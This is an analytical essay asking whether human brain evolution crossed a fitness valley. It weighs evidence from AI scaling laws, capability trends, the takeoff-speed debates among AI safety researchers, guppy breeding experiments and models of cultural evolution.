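The formulas describe mutations that help from the start, so they can't rule out an occasional harmful mutation that became useful later. They also measure offspring rather than intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that a small mental advantage may have brought a disproportionate reward if hominids preferred clever mates. He also accepts that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolution, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. His inference works best as a claim about the average benefit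 of greater intelligence over millions of years, in a lineage already evolving toward it.

Yudkowsky and Shulman disagree about how much those returns favored bigger brains over better algorithms. Shulman attributes a large part of the difference between humans and other primates to a bigger brain with more time to learn. Yudkowsky replies that the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner. He therefore attributes most of the difference to better algorithms. If he is right, larger networks of the same design may not be enough, and the outer search will have to find better designs.

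He also doubts that a stage that benefited an animal must be profitable for a company. In the 2021 discussion, he allowed that AI might reach roughly the level of a chimpanzee, which would not be worth much, and then advance very quickly once it could think in a fully general way. An investor would then face a development gap, even if every comparable step had benefited our ancestors.

### Smooth curves from small models to large ones

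For artificial networks, the main evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss on examples outside the training set, and C is the amount of computation, though it can also stand for model size or data. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and A and α are positive constants that come from the fit. With illustrative values of 0.05 for α, 1.9 for the floor and 2.9 for the current loss, ten times as much computation multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls to 2.79. The loss keeps falling as computation grows, but halving the part above the floor, to reach a loss of 2.4, would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

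Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. They recommended increasing training data more slowly than model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, which is now called Chinchilla scaling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier error partly to using small models and not counting some of the weights. They estimate that the better recipe reduces computation by less than a factor of ten across much of the range in current use. A company that followed the old recipe would have spent more than necessary on computation, but it could still have improved its models.

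The formula cannot represent a valley, because L always falls as C rises, so evidence has to come from measured models. Among the 117 models trained on computer code in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), larger models had lower loss at every fixed amount of data. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a fit to models of particle-physics data, using only runs with up to 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. The fit predicted the losses of five new models to within 1 percent, although the largest used 113 times as much computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude in model size, but it is an observed regularity and could break down beyond the range tested.

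Some of the smoothness comes from how researchers select the points. For each size and budget, the particle-physics study tried different learning rates and random starting points and kept only the run with the lowest loss. Gundlach and colleagues likewise fit their curves to the best results at each level of computation. Both choices make sense for predicting how a good training run will perform, but they leave out the bad runs. Careless tuning can also spoil the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that other researchers have found that scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that fits from small models are unreliable. With rigorous tuning, it finds scaling laws even at a few million weights, but it advises care in extrapolating them.

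Together, these studies are good evidence that enlarging a well-tuned model doesn't have to raise its loss at any size along the way. But loss is an average over many kinds of examples, so it can fall even while results on particular tasks get worse before they improve with size.

### A smooth route may lead to the wrong place

A steadily falling loss shows little about what a network will eventually be able to do. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trains networks to predict random walks, in which a point moves at random through a web of connections. Power laws of the kind above fit the results nearly as well as they fit results on natural language, and sometimes better. Yet a network that improves at predicting random walks gets no closer to holding a conversation. The case for language models therefore has to rest on what human text contains and what a network must learn in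 order to predict it.

Two designs can also both improve smoothly as they grow, yet differ widely in how much computation they need to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Both improved with size. To reach a loss of 3.4, adjusted for the loss floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and to reach a lower loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The models had at most 29 million weights, so larger estimates of the gap depend on extrapolation.

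Researchers who had kept enlarging LSTMs would have seen steady progress while falling further behind the Transformer. They couldn't have learned this from their loss curve, because it contains no information about designs they hadn't tried. This supports part of Branwen's argument, that the rate of improvement matters more than the score at any one size. But the Transformer was already ahead at the sizes tested, so switching to the better design didn't require crossing a valley of worse scores.

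A company may also fail to profit from lowering a model's loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. The example shows why "every step lowers the loss" and "every step pays" are separate claims, but one discontinued product doesn't establish a development gap, since OpenAI may have had a better use for its computers.

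### What happened when the training changed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025.

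The increase in pace roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of for predicting the next word in existing text. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year.

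Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four other measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three: a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, the capabilities index, and the length of task that a model can complete half the time, as measured by the research group METR. For each of the three, two separate straight lines fit the data better than the other curves Epoch AI tried. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in METR's measure to October 2024, when its growth accelerated by 40 percent.

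In 2021 Shulman said that "huge kinks" in the loss curves for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, would count against his view. The kinks would have to come from a single discovery with a much larger effect than the Transformer's, not just from more computation. Epoch AI's figures show progress speeding up without a sudden leap to a new level. They fit Shulman's expectation better than Yudkowsky's, but only loosely, because they track a benchmark index rather than a loss curve.

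The record is less useful for finding valleys, because a line that shows the best score so far can never fall. If a company trained three disappointing models before a good one, only the good one would move the line. The timing also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the whole acceleration, since companies were changing their designs, data and budgets too.

The models without reasoning continued to improve, though more slowly, so the older route had not reached a dead end. But much of the recent gain came after researchers changed what they rewarded, and a new reward gives the network a different landscape. When weights are at a local optimum for predicting text, small changes to them may still improve a score based on whether a proof is correct. Researchers have so far kept finding steps that improve their models, and some of those steps replaced the objective. That favours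 the view that every step toward intelligence brings a gain, provided that researchers' choices in the outer search count as steps. The evidence is much weaker for a network that only lowers one fixed loss.

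## The view that evolution says little about training

People on both sides of this disagreement use the history of life as evidence about machines. Lehman and Stanley point to natural selection's lack of a final goal, while Yudkowsky points to the steady growth of hominid brains. Other writers doubt that this history reveals much about neural networks. If they are right, knowing whether a fitness valley lay between apes and humans would not help predict whether there will be one in training.

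Most of these writers were discussing the related question of how suddenly AI will improve as it approaches human ability (its "takeoff"). The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans developed science and cities. Some researchers infer that a small improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do. The same history could also mean that extra intelligence brought almost no benefit for a long time and then a great deal. In AI, a long period of almost no benefit would be a development gap.

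### Selection for something else

Paul Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection hardly worked on skill at technology, science or passing on knowledge until late in human evolution. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on these skills, so fairly simple changes to a chimpanzee might improve them a great deal. Once our ancestors' circumstances changed and the skills began to affect reproduction, the skills could improve quickly.

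Christiano gives two reasons for the late start. Selection cannot favour a skill for the help it will give an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot. He argues more generally that a search improves gradually on the score it uses but can change very fast on any other measure. He expects developers to select AI systems for usefulness, so usefulness should improve fairly steadily.

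Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrates the claim in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). In his example, a student studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity. The years of practice make algebra easy, so the student's algebra scores would leap suddenly while their physics scores rose steadily. The leap would reflect what the student was trying to learn, not a threshold in algebra itself.

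The same distinction applies to valleys. Suppose the scores of 10, 8 and 15 for designs A, B and C in the earlier example measure fitness, and the same designs score 20, 30 and 40 on a reasoning test. Natural selection stops at A, but a developer who selects for reasoning goes through B to C. If the fitness scores were instead 10, 11 and 15 and the reasoning scores 20, 12 and 40, natural selection would reach C and the developer would get stuck at A. A valley in one score predicts a valley in the other only if the two scores rise and fall together along the route.

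### What developers select for

Developers do not measure intelligence directly either. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano, points out that they have mostly used narrow substitutes, such as skill at a game, and may never have a true measure to optimize. Ngo also worries that developers may train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. Training could then fail to reward an important ability, much as evolution did not reward culture in chimpanzees.

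Shah replies that the target of the search matters more than the developers' skill. Even if developers were as clumsy as natural selection, he would expect steady progress as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness. His argument concerns the outer search, in which developers can replace the loss between training runs. The objection about narrow substitutes applies most strongly within a single run, where training reduces the loss even if the loss is a poor guide to usefulness.

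When AI developers began to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, Epoch AI's index rose faster but did not leap, which is roughly what Christiano's argument predicts. But the change also weakens one of his contrasts between evolution and AI development. He wrote that evolution can quickly start selecting for something it had ignored, and that nothing similar would happen to AI projects. The move to rewarding correct answers was a similar change, though much milder.

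*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* goes further and treats human evolution as only weak evidence that AI will improve in jumps. The argument for jumps is that evolution moves in small steps, so a rapid rise in ability means the landscape of intelligence has cliffs, and a search that always heads in the steepest direction is especially likely to run into them. But the rise was rapid only by geological standards. A trait that shifts by a thousandth of a standard deviation per generation moves 100 standard deviations in 100,000 generations without any steep step.

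Ngo looks for where Christiano's argument would fail by asking why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives a 40 percent chance that the main reason is that culture would be of little use to them without better general and social skills, 45 percent that selection didn't directly favour it, and 15 percent that it is too complex for them to acquire. He calls these very rough guesses. The disagreement depends on which explanation is right. A failure of selection would be specific to evolution, but if culture is useless or out of reach until other abilities are in place, a neural network could face the same obstacle.

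He also proposes a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for their apparent progress toward building a technological civilization. If the monkeys improved more steadily than our ancestors did, the human leap would have happened because natural selection had not favored such progress. Shah expected steadier progress, while Ngo leaned slightly toward a leap much like the human one. Nobody can run the experiment, and the fossil record can't replace it because it shows only what happened under selection for fitness.

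Ngo later moved closer to Christiano's view. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he argues that chimpanzees evolved without an accumulated culture, so selection only weakly favoured the skills for using one. AI systems train on human language from the beginning, so later systems can't make a large gain by learning to use culture.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded by a similar argument from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In a comment reproduced in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, he says he doesn't find it intuitive that a lack of selection for scientific ability explains how quickly hominids became good at science. Fast progress under weak selection needs an explanation, and the simplest is that the improvements were easy to find. That would count against a deep valley just before humans, although there could still have been one earlier.

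### The genome as source code

Some researchers expect gradient descent to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) much as evolution produced the brain. AGI here means AI that can build up an understanding of subjects that are new to it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, argues that this compares evolution with the wrong thing. He illustrates the comparison he prefers with a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man.

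| Human intelligence | The Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers wrote to train and run the program |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

Evolution has no row in this table because engineers have taken over its role. Byrnes says that people usually copy nature this way, by doing the design work themselves. The engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than breeding thousands of random body plans and keeping the best flyers.

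He also explains that engineers use automated search for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, has to recognise trucks of every shape and colour but can process thousands of pictures a second. Search is less suited to learning algorithms, which may need weeks on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again. Trying a million classifiers on one picture each takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 pictures a second, while trying a million learning algorithms for two weeks each, one after another, takes more than 38,000 years.

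If Byrnes is right, the question of fitness valleys applies to the design of the learning algorithm rather than to the training run. If our ancestors' brains did pass through a stage of lower fitness, the equivalent in AI would be a series of learning algorithms in which the middle ones work worse than the established one. Gradient descent does not go through this series.

Engineers do face fitness valleys, but they have options that a lineage of animals lacks. They can keep a poor prototype for years and study why it fails. If they understand the principle well enough, they can build the finished design without making every intermediate version work. A valley can still delay them, and Ngo gives the example of AI researchers dismissing neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks. A valley between designs therefore takes time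 and money to cross, but it blocks progress only if everyone gives up.

A valley within a training run would correspond to something in the second row of the table, such as a child getting worse at a task while learning a better way to do it. Evidence about such valleys would come from studies of learning, not from the fitness of our ancestors.

The biggest weakness in Byrnes's case is that training can itself produce a learning algorithm. GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from its input and apply it, using a procedure that no engineer wrote. Byrnes acknowledges this but does not think this type of learning is enough for AGI. If it is enough, gradient descent will have produced the learning algorithm, and the comparison with brain evolution becomes relevant again. His argument also assumes that people remain the main designers. He accepts automated search for settings such as the number of layers,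 but a large automated search over whole algorithms would look much more like evolution.

### Learning that died with the animal

Quintin Pope attributes the human leap to something that AI developers do not do. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to researchers who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that outpaces the methods for controlling it. These researchers often cite human evolution as a precedent.

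Pope argues that in most species, each generation learns a great deal but passes on only genetic changes. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a generation of 20 years. In that time, natural selection updates the genome once. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Once culture began preserving that much, our ancestors' progress would have accelerated dramatically even if their brains had hardly changed.

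AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and use small models to plan it. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. To copy evolution, developers would instead have to train a network for billions of steps, delete it, make one small adjustment to the design and start again.

Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like a similar waste. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computation than the last, so reusing earlier work would save little. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent as much as the newest.

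On Pope's account, individual ability rose smoothly as brains grew or became more efficient, but the gains mattered little until knowledge could accumulate. The leap would then have required no valley or threshold in the brain. There could still have been a plateau just before culture took hold, as in Shulman's account. Byrnes describes a chicken-and-egg problem at that stage, since early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody listened, or to listen if nobody shared any. A language model doesn't have this problem because the human text it trains on already exists.

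Some critics doubt Pope's history. They point out that animals pass on more than genes. Young monkeys can imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If animals could already pass on learned behaviour, it would be strange for such a large benefit to go unused for so long. These critics suggest that culture may have been a new search in its own right, in which ideas competed and spread from brain to brain. It could have begun with something small and specific, such as an advance in language, instead of a gradual increase in how much each generation passed on. Nobody knows whether AI lacks a similar small piece, so on this account Pope can't rule out a similar jump.

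AI systems also lose much of what they learn. When Pope wrote his essay, a chatbot that had worked something out in one conversation could not use it in the next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* reports a comment by Byrnes on the essay, which pointed out that language models could not keep learning by themselves as humans do. AlphaZero could, and it mastered board games by playing against itself. The bottleneck in chatbots was less severe than the one Pope describes in animals, because a company could save a chatbot's conversations and train the next model on them. But removing this bottleneck might still speed up progress.

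Pope himself accepts that AI systems could improve very quickly by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data that gives them useful abilities. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, finds both processes very similar to culture, since humans also worked out how to teach one another and prepared lessons for their children. Pope expects a smaller jump than the human one, because neither process would suddenly introduce a form of learning many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz replies that many copies of a human-level researcher, all working at machine speed, might do so.

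### How much evidence is left

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about what counts as evidence. Let G be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to improve in sudden leaps. By the usual rule for updating probabilities,

odds of G after seeing the human leap = odds of G before × P(leap if G is true) / P(leap if G is false)

Pope argues that culture made the human leap almost certain whether or not G is true, so both probabilities on the right are close to 1 and the odds stay the same. Mowshowitz argues that if civilization had instead developed gradually over millions of years, we would surely count that as evidence against a sudden leap in AI. The leap that did happen must therefore count as evidence for one.

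He is right that the evidence can't be zero, but it can be very small. Suppose the leap was certain if G is true and 99 percent likely if G is false. A gradual history would then have refuted G, but the leap that did occur raises a 20 percent belief in G to only 20.2 percent.

The size of the update depends mostly on how confident we are in Pope's explanation. Suppose someone believes the leap was certain if either G or Pope's explanation is true, and impossible if both are false. If they are 80 percent confident in Pope's explanation, the leap raises their belief in G from 20 percent to about 24 percent. If they are 50 percent confident, their belief in G rises to 33 percent. Doubts about how culture began therefore give evolution some weight as evidence, but not enough to support a confident forecast.

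Pope accepts that evolution and AI development share some causes, such as more learning leading to more progress. This implies that AI performance will keep improving with computation, as it has so far, but it implies a leap in human evolution, because culture suddenly allowed a vast amount of learning to accumulate. He also rejects the suggestion that evolution should be compared to programmers instead of gradient descent, because programmers' reasons for choosing a training method are nothing like the causes that shaped the brain.

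In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich apply similar reasoning to the claim that natural selection will give AI systems selfish drives. They argue that processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, so a trait that natural selection produced in animals need not appear in AI. For fitness valleys, we therefore have to ask what creates them and whether the same cause is present in training.

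### A bird's wing and a language model's arithmetic

In an invented example, an animal with a fitness of 10 uses its forelimbs for grasping. Lengthening them halfway into wings subtracts 3 for a weaker grip and adds only 1 for short glides, so its fitness falls to 8. Full wings subtract 5 for grip but add 12 for flight, which brings its fitness to 17. The valley exists in this example because the wing requires a limb that the animal already uses for something else, and because it brings little benefit until it is nearly complete. A real half-wing may have been useful in other ways.

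Suppose a language model is learning to add numbers whose sums have three digits. At first it guesses each digit at random, and then it learns the last digit, the middle digit and the first digit in turn. The usual loss for each digit is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct digit. Each digit adds about 2.3 to the loss while the model is guessing at random, and nothing once the model is certain of the correct digit.

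| Digits learned | Loss for the whole answer | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| Last | 4.6 | 1% |
| Last two | 2.3 | 10% |
| All three | 0 | 100% |

The right-hand column shows very little progress until the end, but the loss falls by the same amount at every stage, so gradient descent favors each step. Addition learned this way has no valley, because partial knowledge lowers the loss immediately without making the model worse at anything else.

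A different network could face a valley. Suppose it has memorized many common sums, has no spare weights, and has a loss of 1.0. To make room for a general method of addition, it must overwrite some of the sums it knows. The loss rises to 1.3 while the new method is half built and falls to 0.1 once it works. This valley has the same causes as the wing's. Animals can't keep their arms for grasping while those arms evolve into wings, but a network with spare weights could keep the memorized sums while it built the new method, and its loss might never rise.

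A fitness valley in the evolution of the wing would predict a similar valley in a network learning arithmetic only if the new ability used material that an old one needs and brought little benefit until it was almost complete. There would also have to be no route around the worse intermediate stages, and the search would have to be unable to accept a temporary drop in score. Fitness and training loss don't have to measure the same thing, but they must penalize the intermediate stage for the same reason. Evolution gives researchers a reason to look for these conditions in a network, but they can only tell whether the conditions are present by examining the network's own weights, loss and training method.

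## Did human intelligence evolve across a fitness valley?

The human lineage crossed a fitness valley if, at some stage, ancestors with slightly better minds left fewer descendants than their relatives, and no evolutionary route avoided that stage. Nobody can count those ancestors' children, so biologists have measured the resources that brains use in living animals, bred fish for larger brains, compared species, and modelled how a capacity for culture could first evolve.

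### The price of a larger brain

According to Isler and van Schaik's *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (2014), the brain uses 20 to 25 percent of an adult human's resting energy and more than 60 percent of a newborn's. An animal cannot save energy by undersupplying its brain in a bad season, because starvation can damage the brain permanently. A larger brain therefore needs more energy all year round. Isler and van Schaik argue that a species can evolve a larger brain only if it reliably takes in more energy or uses less on something else, such as digestion, movement or offspring.

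Different animals seem to meet the energy needs of larger brains in different ways. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that primates did so by evolving smaller guts. Isler and van Schaik tested this on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates, and found that it was not a general rule, although it may still hold for humans. Birds with larger brains tend to have smaller flight muscles. Primates whose food supply changes a lot with the seasons tend to have smaller brains for their size.

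*Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* reports that the energy a brain uses rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Great apes eat raw food, which yields few calories per hour of feeding, and they can feed for only so many hours a day. An ape can therefore sustain a very large body or a very large number of neurons, but not both. This would explain why gorillas are heavier than humans but have much smaller brains. Our ancestors probably escaped this limit when they began to cook.

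If a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, the next billion neurons take about as much energy as the last billion did. Energy use alone would then not create a fitness valley. There would be a valley only if the benefits of extra neurons came late, or if some other disadvantage rose steeply and then fell.

### Guppies with larger brains

Comparisons between species cannot show what happens to a population when its brains get larger. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, studied this directly by breeding guppies, small tropical fish that reproduce quickly. They began with three populations of 75 pairs each. Weighing a brain requires dissection, so they let every pair produce at least two clutches before killing the parents and weighing their brains.

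*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the selection. For each pair of parents, the researchers measured how far each fish's brain weight was from the weight expected for its body length, then added the two differences. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained one. In each later generation, offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each line became the next parents. By the fifth generation, the two lines differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

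After only two generations, large-brained females did better on a learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. In the test, the fish learned that food appeared beside a card with a certain number of symbols, either two or four. The symbols on the four-symbol card were half the size of those on the other, so both cards had the same printed area. The researchers then took the food away, made all the symbols equal in size, and noted which card each fish swam to first.

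The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test measured learning. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or large-brained fish might have liked one of the cards. In their reply, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal and colleagues said that every fish had fed every day, and that untrained large-brained and small-brained fish from the same lines showed no clear difference in which card they preferred. They also reported that large-brained males learned a maze faster than small-brained males when the reward was a female instead of food.

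Later tests gave mixed results. Brain size did not predict how 96 seventh-generation females went about learning when researchers repeatedly switched which choice brought a reward. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, large-brained females survived better among predators, but brain size did not affect male survival.

The survival result matters because a laboratory tank removes most of the situations in which a larger brain helps. It has no predators, and food arrives on schedule, so the fish bear the full burden of a larger brain and get little of the benefit. Suppose a small-brained female produces 20 young a month and lives for 10 months, for a total of 200. A large-brained female who produces 17 a month must live almost 12 months to match her. She probably won't live that long in a safe pond, so selection there will favor smaller brains. In a dangerous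 river, a larger brain might extend her life enough to more than make up for the slower breeding, and it would then raise her fitness.

The guppy experiment shows that larger brains can evolve within a few generations and that fish with larger brains have fewer offspring. It cannot establish that there is a fitness valley, because nobody knows whether guppies with still larger brains would do better than the original fish. Aiello also told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

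### The grey ceiling

In large, slow-growing animals, the main drawback of a larger brain may be that it delays reproduction. Larger-brained mammals start breeding later and wait longer between births, and their longer lives only partly make up for this. Above a certain brain size, which Isler and van Schaik call the "grey ceiling", a population would reproduce too slowly to recover from a run of bad years.

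To measure this, Isler and Van Schaik (2009), in *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?*, used the fastest rate at which a population could grow, r. It comes from an equation that the ecologist Lamont Cole published in 1954:

b · e^(−rα) − b · e^(−r(ω+1)) = 1 − e^(−r)

Here α is a mother's age at her first birth, ω is her age at her last, and b is the number of daughters she has per year. The equation assumes that no female dies before her last birth. If 2 percent die each year at every age, the growth rate falls by 2 percentage points. The table applies the equation to three invented apes.

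| | Ape that raises young alone | The same ape with a larger brain | Larger brain and shared childcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last birth | 15 and 45 years | 20 and 50 years | 20 and 50 years |
| Time between births | 7 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Fastest growth per year | 2.8% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Growth if 2% die each year | 0.8% | −0.7% | 2.1% |

The middle population dies out unless the larger brain also helps individuals live longer. If it cut yearly deaths from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, that population would grow by 0.9 percent a year. This is slightly faster than the small-brained population, so natural selection could favour the larger brain. But the species would be fragile, because it would need at least 55 years to recover from losing half its members, compared with 25 years before.

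A ceiling of this kind differs from a valley in two ways. Selection acts on differences between individuals within a population, so each increase in brain size could benefit the individual that had it while the species declined toward extinction. Further increases in brain size alone also would not lead to a better form, because apes with human-sized brains that raised their young without help could not maintain their population.

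In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025), Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues estimate that the upper limit on brain size for apes that raise young alone is about 665 cubic centimetres. Female bonobos average 326, female gorillas 434, and women 1,213. They think our ancestors exceeded this limit because fathers, grandmothers and others helped to feed and carry infants. Mothers could then wean earlier and have the next child before the previous one was independent.

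Shared childcare is like design D in the example with designs A to D, where making the changes in another order avoided the drop. Marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, also share childcare, so the habit doesn't require a large brain. If it came first and helped mothers immediately, the brain could then grow without any stage of lower fitness. Burkart and colleagues cite evidence from teeth that extensive childcare by others preceded the large brains of modern humans, and that earlier hominids of the genus *Australopithecus* had already begun weaning their young sooner.

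Other primates fit the hypothesis less well. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* points out that shared childcare goes with larger brains in some groups of mammals but not among non-human primates. Marmosets and tamarins have small brains for their body weight, and they have used the extra help to produce more young than any other primates. Isler and van Schaik reply that the helpers in these species mostly carry infants, and that much of the brain's growth happens in the womb, where helpers can't contribute. They may be right, but humans are then the only primates in which shared childcare is supposed to have produced a large brain.

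Birds fit the theory better. In most bird species whose young hatch helpless, the mother has help feeding them, and Isler and Van Schaik found no steep fall in growth rate with brain size in these species. They suggest this is why large brains evolved independently far more often in birds than in mammals.

### A capacity for culture with nothing to copy

Rats, pigeons, chimpanzees and octopuses all learn from others of their kind. Cumulative culture, in which people keep adding to what earlier generations knew, is much rarer. Boyd and Richerson (1996) offered an explanation in *Why culture is common, but cultural evolution is rare*. In both of their mathematical models, a mental capacity for cumulative culture persists easily once it is common but has great difficulty spreading when rare, because its benefit is access to accumulated knowledge, and the first few individuals with the capacity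 have none to learn from.

A simplified calculation shows how this can create a valley. Let p be the share of a population that has the capacity, c its cost, and B its benefit when everyone has it. If the benefit grows in proportion to p, then

fitness with the capacity = 1 − c + B · p

and fitness without it is 1. The capacity spreads only when p is greater than c/B. With a cost of 2 percent and a benefit of 20 percent, the threshold is 10 percent of the population. A single carrier among 1,000 has a fitness of 0.9802, so selection removes the capacity. If everyone had it, their fitness would be 1.18.

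In this valley, unlike the one in the example with designs A, B and C, the gene variant stays the same and its fitness depends on how many individuals carry it. Selection acts on the difference in fitness between carriers and non-carriers, which starts at almost the full 2 percent, even though the population's average fitness never falls below 0.9995, the low it reaches when 5 percent are carriers. If the capacity had no fitness penalty, the valley would become a plateau, at least for the first few carriers.

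The simplest way to avoid the valley is for the capacity to be useful for something else. Suppose better imitation also helps a young ape learn ordinary skills from its mother, such as cracking nuts, and this raises its fitness by 2.5 percent. The first carrier then has a fitness of about 1.005, so there is no valley. Shulman makes this type of argument when he says that intelligence was already useful in social life. The argument requires the early, modest use of the capacity to add more to fitness than the capacity takes away, which nobody has measured in our ancestors.

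People might also have crossed the threshold in small groups. In a band of 20, two carriers make up 10 percent, so a mother and her child could be enough. But a band that small invents and remembers less. If this lowers the benefit to 8 percent, the threshold rises to 25 percent, or five people. Shared childcare could also have helped here by giving infants several adults to learn from.

A changing environment could raise the value of copying. The title of Walker's interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson* credits "Ice Age climate chaos" with making humans cultural animals. When conditions change over a few centuries, genes adapt too slowly to keep up, but parents' knowledge is still mostly correct. When conditions change every year, that knowledge is out of date. Copying is therefore most useful at intermediate rates of change. But other apes lived through the same ice ages, so climate can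 be only part of the explanation.

Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed a more gradual route in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). In their computer model, larger brains are harder to sustain but can store more useful knowledge, which helps individuals survive. Individuals gain that knowledge by working things out for themselves or by copying others. Larger brains can begin to evolve because individual learning is useful. This learning creates knowledge worth copying, and as the stock of knowledge grows, a still larger brain becomes worthwhile.

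In that model, no one has to bear the burden of a cultural capacity while there is nothing to copy. But most simulated lineages never reach a runaway increase in brains and knowledge. That increase needs accurate copying, ancestors who are already good at learning alone, surroundings in which knowledge saves lives, and a breeding system in which no small group has most of the offspring. The model shows that a route without a valley can exist, but it was not built to test whether our ancestors took it. The narrow range of suitable conditions would itself explain why cumulative culture is rare.

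Pope's explanation of the human leap through culture begins after this obstacle, so it does not show whether a valley came first.

### A brain that kept growing

Fossil skulls give the best evidence against a long valley. Brains in our lineage grew from roughly 600 to 1,300 cubic centimetres over the past 2 million years, and Isler and van Schaik describe this growth as continuous, though not at a constant rate. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, if larger brains had lowered fitness for most of that time, selection should have shrunk them.

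Growth on this scale could still hide a short valley. At 25 years per generation, 2 million years is 80,000 generations, and brain size grew by an average of about 0.001 percent per generation. A period of lower fitness lasting 500 generations would span 12,500 years, which could easily fall between one datable skull and the next. Skulls also show brain size but not fitness, so if a population in a valley had slightly larger brains and slightly fewer children than its ancestors, the fossils would show only the larger brains.

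Brains may also have grown for reasons unrelated to intelligence. *Homo erectus* had a larger body than earlier hominids, and *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* cites genetic modelling by the anthropologist Mark Grabowski that suggests brain and body size evolved together. If genes for a larger body also enlarge the brain, selection for body size could have increased brain size even when selection would not have favoured the extra intelligence by itself. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that sustained brain growth implies high returns on thinking, though brains also grew relative to bodies.

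The growth was fast compared with other mammals. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* estimates that relative brain size evolved 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. The estimate covers the whole branch, so it cannot show whether the pace was steady.

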